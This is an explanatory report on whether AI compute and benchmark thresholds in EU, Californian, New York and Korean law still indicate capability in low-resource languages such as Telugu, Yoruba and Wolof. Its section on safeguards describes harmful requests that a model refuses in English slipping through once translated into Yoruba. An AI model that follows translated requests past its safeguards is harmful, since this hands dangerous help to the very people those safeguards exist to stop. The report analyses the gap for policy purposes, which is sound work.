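# Do AI capability thresholds in regulation hold in low-resource languages?

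## What capability thresholds measure and where language comes in

A capability threshold is a line in a law, an official proposal or a company policy that separates the most powerful AI models from the rest. Regulators or the company treat models above the line as powerful enough to need extra duties or safeguards, such as risk assessments, incident reports or filters that block harmful requests. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have all adopted such thresholds since 2024. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and do not work equally well in every language. A model that explains a contract correctly in English may get the same contract wrong in Wolof, which millions of people speak in Senegal. A Senegalese regulator who wants to borrow a foreign threshold therefore has to ask whether it still indicates what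 a model can do in the languages spoken there.

Lawmakers set thresholds because they cannot examine every model and do not want to burden every developer. California's legislature gave this reason in its 2025 statute, whose text appears in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It wanted to track serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Ideally, a threshold would measure capability itself, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Nobody can observe that directly in a model, so lawmakers need a proxy, usually training computation or test scores.

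### Compute thresholds and benchmark thresholds

A compute threshold is a capability threshold set by the amount of calculation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations.

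Developers train a language model on tokens, the short chunks into which software cuts text before the model processes it. A common English word is often a single token and a rarer word several. A widely used rule of thumb puts the training computation of a standard text model at

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. Six times 10^11 times 1.7 × 10^13 is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU line. The formula has no entry for the language of the text. Seventeen trillion tokens of English and seventeen trillion tokens drawn from two hundred languages give the same result.

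A benchmark threshold is a capability threshold set by scores on standard tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, such as several thousand four-option exam questions, and a threshold might be set at 80 percent correct. The questions are usually written in English. A score on an English test is direct evidence only of how well a model performs in English, so its performance in another language, such as Yoruba, has to be inferred.

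Lawmakers turned to compute first because it has practical advantages. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, but can run a benchmark only on a finished model. California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, considering whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does better than test scores on all three criteria, but test scores are a closer measure of capability because they record what a model did rather than how much compute its developer used.

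### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text for training and testing, however many people speak it. Telugu has more than 80 million speakers in India, yet it is on most lists of low-resource languages.

The scheme researchers cite most often for classifying languages by available data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi et al., 2020). It sorts 2,485 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, based on how much unlabeled text and labeled data each language has. Unlabeled text is measured by the number of Wikipedia articles. Labeled data, which is text that people have annotated to train or test software, is measured by the number of datasets in two large catalogs. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 4 includes Korean and Russian. Class 0, with almost no data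 of either kind, holds 2,191 languages, or about 88 percent of the total. Researchers often call classes 0 to 2 low-resource.

The classes are a rough guide. Telugu is in class 1, below Wolof and Yoruba in class 2, even though the Telugu Wikipedia is many times larger than the Wolof one, because the boundary between those classes depends on labeled datasets. The counts are also several years old, and they do not measure how much text in a language any particular developer used. The problem is not confined to Africa and Asia, since Irish and Maltese, both official languages of the EU, are also in class 2.

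### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act is the most elaborate of the four laws. Its Article 51 governs "general-purpose" models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and identifies a subset "with systemic risk". A model enters this subset if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Evaluators establish high-impact capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, but Article 51 sets no benchmark score. The law also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

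Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they at least equal what the best existing models have demonstrated. It calls training computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and it counts the computation used for generating synthetic training data and for later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as well as for the main training run. The recital calls for adjusting the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with benchmarks. Both thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This is the closest the law comes to setting a standard that a threshold has to meet, and researchers can test whether a threshold meets it in a language such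 as Telugu.

For the Commission's own decisions, the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- the training computation, or proxies such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
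- reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can revise the 10^25 compute threshold by itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. As of April 2026, it had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi had reported for the regulatory news service MLex in 2025 that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarized an internal note that made a review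 of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria.

Two later events could have changed the threshold but apparently did not. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to missing technical standards and unfinished national governance. Then, on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. As far as the public record shows, no delegated act has altered the threshold, which is still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. If the Commission raises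 it, more models will fall below it, and it will matter more whether those models are in fact not powerful.

California and New York use a figure ten times higher. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including fine-tuning and other later modifications. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Among other things, these companies must publish the capability thresholds that they set themselves to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

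New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same definitions. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the earlier article with one that has the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The codified version, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, has the same numbers and takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not bind anyone yet.

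Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the computation threshold to a presidential decree, as Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. The act and its decree both took effect on January 22, 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three conditions for the act's safety duties, which are training computation above 10^26 FLOP, use of state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A system must meet all three, so training computation above the threshold is not enough by itself. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also joins the conditions with "and". The responsible ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

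| Law | Compute line | What else decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | above 10^25 FLOP | the Commission can designate models below the line | in force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 operations | heavier duties above $500 million revenue | enacted September 29, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 operations | heavier duties above $500 million revenue | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
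| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | advanced technology and broad impact, both also required | in force since January 22, 2026, fines mostly deferred |

Article 51, Annex XIII and Recital 111 do not mention which language anyone should test a model in, and neither do the California and New York definitions. Both states do require a developer to publish "the languages supported by the frontier model" when it releases one, a duty that New York has codified in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. But a company can list Yoruba without having run a single test in it, and the summaries of risk assessments that large developers must publish need not state which language the assessors used. The Korean criteria, as the International Trade Administration summarizes them, do not mention a testing language either, though companies may have to give users notices in Korean. If Korea does specify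 a language for tests, it will probably do so in the detailed criteria that the draft decree left to a separate public notice.

An evaluator who tests only in English currently breaks no rule, but nothing in Article 51 of the EU AI Act prevents the Commission from treating a Maltese test as an appropriate technical tool, or from considering the mix of languages when it assesses the quality of a training set. A harmonized technical standard could settle how to account for language, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In October 2025, the Commission announced that its Joint Research Centre had published outside experts' studies on classifying models, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities.

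### Three claims about another language

Someone who carries a threshold over into another language is relying on at least one of these claims:

- **Claim A:** a model above the line is also powerful in that language.
- **Claim B:** a model below the line is not powerful in any language.
- **Claim C:** safeguards that testers judged adequate in English are adequate in that language.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act defines a powerful model by comparison with the most advanced models, which can be read in two ways when the model is used in a language other than English. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on an exam in English and 60 percent on the same exam in Wolof, and a smaller model scores 58 percent in Wolof. The smaller model is mediocre if the standard is what models can do in English, but almost at the frontier if the standard is what they can do in Wolof. The first reading fits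 the recital better, since its wording ties capability to no particular language, and a dangerous skill is equally dangerous whatever language the user types in. The second may matter more to a government that wants to know which models will shape its own market. A regulator has to choose a reading before testing, because a model can count as powerful under one but not the other.

Each of the claims can have exceptions. If a threshold only has to be a strong predictor, its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong and in which direction. The examples below are invented, with numbers chosen to make the failures easy to see.

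Claim A fails when a model's power does not carry over from the languages that dominated its training. For example, a model might be trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of it on English and Chinese text. It might then answer 90 of 100 medical questions correctly in English and 48 of the same 100 in Wolof, where guessing among four options would give 25. The language gap, the difference between the English score and the score on the same test in the other language, would be 42 points. The EU would still be right to classify this model as it does, because Article 51 concerns the model as a whole and being powerful in English is enough. But a health ministry would be wrong to take the classification as a sign that the model could advise nurses in Wolof.

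Claim B fails when a modest amount of computation is enough to produce a highly capable model in one language. For example, a company in Hyderabad might train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly on Telugu text that it has collected and cleaned itself. The model could be unremarkable in English but perform as well in Telugu as the world's best models do in English. This failure does more harm to the law than a failure of Claim A, because the threshold misses a model that is powerful, even if only in Telugu. Claim B is also much harder to confirm, because a regulator would have to test every language, while a single language is enough to refute it.

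The laws depend on Claim B to different degrees. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is powerful but does not presume that a model below it is weak, and the Commission can still designate the Hyderabad model using Annex XIII. In practice, someone would first have to check its Telugu scores. California and New York have no such route, so a model at or below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model there, whatever it can do. California's legislators recognized this gap, though they were not thinking of languages. They wrote in the findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

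Claim C concerns how a model behaves after it has crossed the threshold and its developer has added safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests in English but only 70 when the same requests are translated into Yoruba. An assessor who saw only the English result would approve a model that complies with 30 of the 100 requests in Yoruba.

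How much that matters depends partly on Claim A. If the model is weak in Yoruba, many of the 30 answers may be too garbled or wrong to help anyone, but if it is strong, they may be as useful as the English answers that the safeguards blocked. Someone who doesn't speak Yoruba can use translation software to write the request and read the reply, so anyone who thinks of trying this can exploit a weakness in one language's safeguards.

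## Checking what training compute says about one language

Training compute works as a proxy for capability because models have improved in a regular way as developers used more of it. Researchers describe this regularity with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the size of its training run. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. The best-known formula, the Chinchilla law, is

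L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer who spends more of it can raise N and D together, and both fractions shrink.

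Models with lower loss tend to score better on tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP with one simple formula and finds the relationship predictable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite the link from compute to loss to capability as a main reason for using compute thresholds, though they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

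Training compute predicts a model's loss less well for a single language than overall, because D, the number of training tokens, doesn't distinguish between languages. A model's loss in Telugu depends on how much of the training text was Telugu, how much the other text helped, how many languages share the parameters, and how the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) handles Telugu script. Two developers can report the same training FLOP for models that differ in all of these ways.

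### One compute budget, two data mixes

A model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 6 × 1.1 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 1 percent below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent, so nobody could be sure which side of the threshold the model is on.

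If 0.01 percent of the tokens are Telugu, the model trains on 1.5 billion Telugu tokens. If a second developer trains a model of the same size on the same number of tokens, but 1 percent of them are Telugu, that model trains on 150 billion Telugu tokens. Both training runs have the same FLOP count, even though the second uses a hundred times as much Telugu.

Languages other than English often make up a small share of training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, note that only 8 percent of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were not English. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 1.2 trillion for all other languages combined.

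Newer scaling laws include the language mix. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) has a separate formula for each language, which takes model size, total data, and every language's share of the data. A compute threshold accounts for model size and total data but not for the shares.

### How much other languages help

A hundredfold difference in Telugu text does not make a model a hundred times better at Telugu, because part of what the model learns from English or Hindi carries over, and the model learns less from text each time it is repeated. For ATLAS, the most detailed public attempt to measure both effects, Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They used a web dataset that covers more than 400 languages and measured loss in 48 of them. About 280 of the models were trained on one language, 240 on two, and 120 on many. The rest started from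 a multilingual model and continued training in a single language.

Their formula keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces D with "effective data", which is the sum of

- the text in the target language
- the text in up to three other languages, each multiplied by a weight for how much it helps
- all remaining text, multiplied by a single weight

Each quantity also has a discount for repeated tokens. If a developer has U unique tokens and trains on D tokens in total, the first pass counts in full and later passes count for less. Once D exceeds U, the total effective number of tokens is U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], where the constant λ sets how fast repeated tokens lose value.

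The two Telugu mixes illustrate this effect, using invented constants. Suppose there are 10 billion unique tokens of Telugu, so the second developer repeats the text 15 times, and λ is 0.5. The second developer's 150 billion tokens are then worth about 30 billion, and the hundredfold advantage falls to twentyfold. Now suppose each token in another language is worth a thousandth of a Telugu token. Both models gain about 15 billion effective tokens, bringing the first to 16.5 billion and the second to 45 billion, so the advantage falls to less than threefold. A regulator who knows only the FLOP total cannot tell whether the advantage is closer to threefold or twentyfold.

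Longpre and colleagues tested several formulas on training runs they had not used for fitting. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a formula no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. For multilingual models, the Chinchilla law with only the target language's tokens counted as data scored 0.64 overall and −0.99 on the largest models. The full ATLAS formula scored 0.98 and 0.89. Its weakest result was 0.82, on data mixes it had not been fitted to, and this fell to 0.66 without the weights for particular languages. Predicting results for new data mixes was therefore hardest, even for a formula that uses far more information than a compute threshold does.

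How much one language helps another varies widely. Longpre and colleagues measured this by comparing a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on a second one. They recorded how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match the loss that the monolingual model reached at 42 billion tokens. If it needed 84 billion, it had read just as much of the target language, so the second language had neither helped nor hurt and the pair scored 0. A pair that needed 63 billion would score +0.5. They measured 80 language pairs this way and estimated the other scores in a table of 1,444.

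English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. On average, languages interfered with each other, but less when they shared a script (−0.23) than when they didn't (−0.39). Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The benefits were often one-sided, and how much language A helped B did not correlate significantly with how much B helped A. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a huge English dataset will help Telugu as much as it would help, say, Spanish.

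### Languages competing for capacity

Adding languages can also make a model worse at the ones it already has, because they compete for a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues added the number of languages, K, to the scaling law:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D_t^β,

where D_t is the number of tokens per language and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. They estimated φ at 0.11, which means that more languages require more parameters for the same loss. They estimated ψ at −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, since the others help. The curse is real in their data but mild. In a summary for Google's research blog, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in *ATLAS*, put the price of doubling the number of languages at 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the data. For four times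 as many languages, the paper gives 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the data.

Multiplying each pair shows that twice the languages needs about 1.96 times the compute, and four times the languages about 3.84 times. Compute therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the number of languages to keep the loss in each one the same. By this formula, a model trained on 100 languages with 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, has about the same loss per language as one trained on 25 languages with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold.

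That calculation assumes equal shares for all languages, which no frontier developer is likely to use, and it extends a trend from models of at most 8 billion parameters to much larger ones. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also finds less of a curse. Its models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on between 25 and 400 languages, showed no significant loss of performance as languages were added. English helped across language families, and a related language was not consistently a better main partner, which fits poorly with the ATLAS result on families. But the finding that English and other languages can share a model without harm holds only if each language has enough tokens, which low-resource languages often lack.

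Researchers have begun to extend this work to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) covers 64 configurations and 400 training endpoints. It analyzes each language's loss separately, because an average would combine different languages with different amounts of text. A regulator who looks at one average multilingual score has the same problem.

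A developer who spreads 10^25 FLOP over hundreds of languages might end up with a model that is not near the frontier in any of them. The EU rules let the provider of such a model try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider.

### Tokenizers

The same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another, and training FLOP depends on the number of tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier work by Petrov and colleagues, which found that token counts varied by a factor of 2 to 15 across languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) summarizes the same work as finding that even closely related European languages can need about 50 percent more tokens than English.

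If Telugu takes four tokens where English takes one, the 1.5 billion Telugu tokens in the example hold as much content as 375 million English tokens, but the formula 6 × N × D counts all 1.5 billion. A developer who builds a better tokenizer and halves the number of Telugu tokens can train on the same text with half the compute, and the model may well improve.

Some of this comes from a software defect. In scripts such as Telugu and Devanagari, known as abugidas, writers mark most vowels with signs attached to a consonant. Many tokenizers first split text into words using a rule that does not treat these signs as letters, so it breaks words at the vowel signs, and no later step can rejoin the pieces. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) finds no such effect in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. The symptoms look like a shortage of data, so a developer may pay for more Telugu text,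 which cannot fix them.

It is harder to say how much tokenizers lower test scores. *The Token Tax* (2025) compares ten models on five subjects and finds that African languages score 30 percentage points below English on average. Accuracy was lower where words were split into more tokens in all 50 regressions, but the association was statistically significant in only 24. Languages with little training text also tend to get worse tokenizers, so the regressions cannot separate the two effects. This hardly matters for judging a compute threshold, because training FLOP doesn't measure how much of the training text was in a given language or how well the tokenizer handles that language.

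### Strong models below the line

The imaginary Hyderabad company built its Telugu model from scratch, but a low-resource language rarely has enough text for that. In ATLAS, the curves for Hindi and Swahili bent upward as the models ran out of new text and trained on the same text again. It is cheaper to take a large open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and continue training it on the language.

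Longpre and colleagues compared continuing from a multilingual model with training from scratch, using models of 2 billion parameters. Continuing gave the lower loss at first, and training from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Most low-resource developers will train on fewer tokens than that. However, the experiment measured loss in small models, so it does not establish that a company could bring an adapted model up to frontier performance in Telugu, and there is little public evidence on whether one could.

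Continuing to train the 110-billion-parameter model on 20 billion Telugu tokens would take 6 × 1.1 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 0.13 percent of the original run's compute, but the model would have seen over fourteen times as much Telugu as before.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who starts from an existing model must include the compute used to train it when checking the total against the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Telugu model's total would be 9.91 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider, with its own legal duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the Telugu model, that would take 5 trillion tokens, or 500 passes through 10 billion tokens of Telugu.

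The rules can give different results. With 200 billion tokens of further training, the cumulative total would reach 1.003 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, but the company would have used only 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training and would not normally count as the provider. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the cutoff for becoming a provider at a third of 10^25 for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another gap in the rules because the developer need not count the compute that trained the larger model. The developer must still count the compute used to generate any training data that it keeps private.

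The one-third rule is deliberately lenient. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning should bring no new duties, so that companies can build on existing models. Under the guidelines, the criterion is indicative and may change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses measuring the change in behavior directly, by comparing a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after modification. For a Telugu fine-tune, that comparison would be far more informative than its FLOP, as long as some of the questions were in Telugu.

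### Regressing scores on compute

A regulator can check how well compute predicts performance in a language with a simple regression. The first step is to collect models on both sides of the threshold and give them the same questions in English and in the other language. Then, for each language separately, fit

score = a + b × log10(compute) + residual.

The slope b is the number of points a model gains, on average, from ten times more compute. The residual is how far a model lies above or below the fitted line. If compute is as informative in Telugu as in English, the slopes should be similar and the residuals about equally small. A lower line for Telugu with the same slope and small residuals would mean that compute still ranks models correctly, but that models trained with a given number of FLOPs score lower in Telugu than in English.

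The five models below are invented. Model 2 is an open-weight model that a company has trained further on Telugu.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | English score | English residual | Telugu score | Telugu residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 62 | −0.8 | 41 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 72 | +2.3 | 68 | +15.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 75 | −1.6 | 45 | −11.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 83 | −0.5 | 66 | +6.4 |
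| 5 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 91 | +0.6 | 60 | −3.2 |

The slope is 13.8 points in English and 7.2 in Telugu, and the average absolute residual is 1.2 points in English and 8.8 in Telugu. Model 3 is above the EU line but weak in Telugu, which counts against Claim A, that a model above the line is also powerful in the language. Model 2 is below the line and has the highest Telugu score. It refutes Claim B, that no model below the line is powerful in any language, only if its score of 68 counts as powerful.

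Five models are too few to estimate the slopes reliably. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Telugu slope runs from about −18 to 33, so it is compatible with compute making no difference. Dropping model 2 alone raises the estimate from 7.2 to 11.7. A regulator would want several dozen models, and should treat those from one developer as related, since they probably share much of their data. The regression should also include release date, because newer models need less compute for the same result. If developers disclose how many Telugu tokens they used, the regulator can add that figure and see whether the residuals shrink.

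The AI Language Proficiency Monitor (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) is the most convenient public source of scores. It is a leaderboard, updated daily, that covers open and closed models in up to 200 languages, with tests of translation, topic classification, general knowledge, science, mathematics and truthfulness. But its automated runs used only 10 questions for each combination of model, task and language. A model that would get 60 percent right in the long run can easily score from 30 to 90 percent on 10 questions. With 500 questions, the margin is about 4 points either way. Software also translated many of the tests, including the general-knowledge questions in 61 languages. The monitor is useful for choosing which languages to examine and for averaging over many languages, but its scores are too noisy for judging one model in Telugu.

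A regulator can measure an open-weight model's loss on Telugu text without using exam questions. Raw loss per token is not comparable between languages with different tokenizers, so *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* uses an adjusted loss, which measures how much better a model predicts the text than a model based only on how often each token occurs. Developers of closed models seldom release the probabilities needed to calculate loss.

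Many developers of closed models publish neither their training compute nor their token counts by language, so outsiders have to estimate them. The Commission is better placed than most regulators because providers who notify it of a model above the compute threshold must report compute to two significant figures, and its AI Office can request documentation of the training data. A regulator in Dakar or Hyderabad would have to ask the companies or the Commission for this information.

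### Compute as a first filter

This is no reason to abandon compute thresholds if they are used only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler defend them for this purpose, largely because compute is easy to measure early and to verify. They would have the threshold trigger notification and evaluation, and would base the choice of safeguards mostly on the evaluation results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position. It opposes using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is even further removed from risk than capability is.

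When a compute threshold is used as a filter, a model above it that is poor in Telugu gets a Telugu evaluation it may not have needed, while a strong Telugu model below it may get no evaluation. Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy remedy because it would also bring in many ordinary models. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch widely used models. For a regional model, the regulator could count users in the region. But users can be counted only after release, so people would already be relying on the model by the time anyone tested it.

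## Applying a benchmark threshold in several languages

A regulator who uses compute as a first filter still has to decide which of the remaining models are powerful, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act suggests benchmarks for this. The most detailed proposal for the EU is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study from the Joint Research Centre (JRC). It is not Commission policy and, according to a notice at the front, does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. But it includes cutoffs, a formula and scores for 33 models, so anyone can work out what would happen if some of the scores came from a test in Yoruba.

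### The JRC method

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models on a basket of six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, exam questions from many academic subjects, with ten answer options each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- part of SWE-bench Verified, in which the model repairs real software
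- part of MLE-bench, in which it does machine-learning engineering

Testing proceeds in stages to save money. If a model scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, the regulator assumes that it does not have high-impact capabilities and stops testing. Otherwise, the model must score at least 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5 to take the remaining tests and receive an overall score. The study describes all three percentages as illustrative.

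The overall score is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The weights come from principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that chooses them so that the sum varies as much as possible from model to model. As a proof of concept, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models, though at least one run, that of DeepSeek-R1, failed. For each benchmark they calculated the mean score m and the spread s, and converted every score x to (x − m) / s so that a test with widely scattered scores would not dominate. PCA then gave each test a weight c. The sum of c × (x − m) / s, called the first principal component, accounted for 69 percent of the variation in the converted scores, and they interpret it as general capability.

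Once m, s and c are fixed, the sum reduces to

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25,

with each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model that is average on all four tests gets about 0. The regulator sets the threshold by choosing a reference model, and the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. GPT-4o scores 0.99, and eight of the other 32 models score higher. The four weights add up to 10.15, so a model with the same result on every test would need about 61.5 percent to reach the line.

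The study's criteria for choosing benchmarks cover general acceptance, generality, room for improvement, public availability and cost. None of them concerns language, and all the benchmarks in the basket are in English. One suggested sign of acceptance, more than 100 citations, would count against a new test in a low-resource language. But the generality criterion favors benchmarks that test skills the others do not, and a regulator could reasonably argue that understanding Yoruba is such a skill.

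### The 65 percent screen in six languages

MMLU-Pro, the first test in the basket, also exists in other languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a parallel version with the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. A language model translated the questions, and professional translators checked some of the translations. The researchers tested 36 models and included 15 in their main comparison. The table below applies the JRC's 65 percent cutoff to those 15.

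| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Best of the 15 | Models at 65 percent or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 11 |
| Telugu | 65.9 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 7 |
| Swahili | 71.9 | 63.4 | 75.0 | 4 |
| Zulu | 65.0 | 53.7 | 67.3 | 2 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 47.7 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passes comfortably in English and Swahili, passes narrowly in Telugu, and exactly meets the threshold in Zulu. All 15 models, including GPT-4.1, fail in Yoruba and Wolof. A regulator in Dakar who screened them in Wolof would conclude that none has high-impact capabilities, while a regulator in Brussels who screened them in English would send 11 to the next stage.

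These results are strong evidence against Claim A, that a model above the line is also powerful in the other language. They are less informative about Claim B, that a model below the line is not powerful in any language. GPT-4o is the only model that fails in English but passes in other languages. It scored 59.9 percent in English, 69.6 in German and 70.1 in Czech. Something probably went wrong in the English run, because GPT-4o is unlikely to be worse at exams in English than in Czech, and Hobbhahn and colleagues measured 73.5 percent for it on the English MMLU-Pro. The other three models that fail in English fail in all 29 languages. But these are general models, and a model adapted to Telugu or Yoruba would be a much better test of Claim B.

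The two studies also prompted the models differently. Both had the models reason step by step before answering, but the JRC procedure uses no worked examples (zero-shot), while the scores above come from prompts with five (five-shot). When Xuan and colleagues compared the two methods on a few models, the examples raised GPT-4.1's score by 3.7 points in English and by more in African languages. Under the JRC's conditions, GPT-4.1 would therefore probably fail in Zulu, and the gaps between English and the African languages would be wider than in the table. The 13.6-point difference between GPT-4o's two English scores is too large for the examples to explain, especially as the run with examples scored lower. A regulator shouldn't combine scores from different studies to decide a case near the cutoff.

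### The formula with a Yoruba score

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has usable results in both studies. It scores 76.3 percent on MMLU-Pro in the JRC table and 1.83 overall. Replacing the English result with its Yoruba result of 47.7 percent lowers the total by 2.60 × (0.763 − 0.477) = 0.74, to about 1.08, which is still above GPT-4o's 0.99. But the model would not have reached the formula, because 47.7 percent fails the first screen.

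In English, the screens don't conflict with the formula. All eight models above the line in the JRC table also pass the screens on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, so the screens only reduce the amount of further testing. If a Yoruba score is used for MMLU-Pro, the screen and the formula can give opposite results, and a regulator would have to decide which one counts.

They disagree because a weighted sum lets good results on one test make up for bad results on another. OpenAI's o3-mini, which leads the JRC table with 3.11, could get every MMLU-Pro question wrong and still score 1.05. DeepSeek-V3's total of 1.08 is also artificial, because it combines a Yoruba exam score with scores from English tests of science, mathematics and programming.

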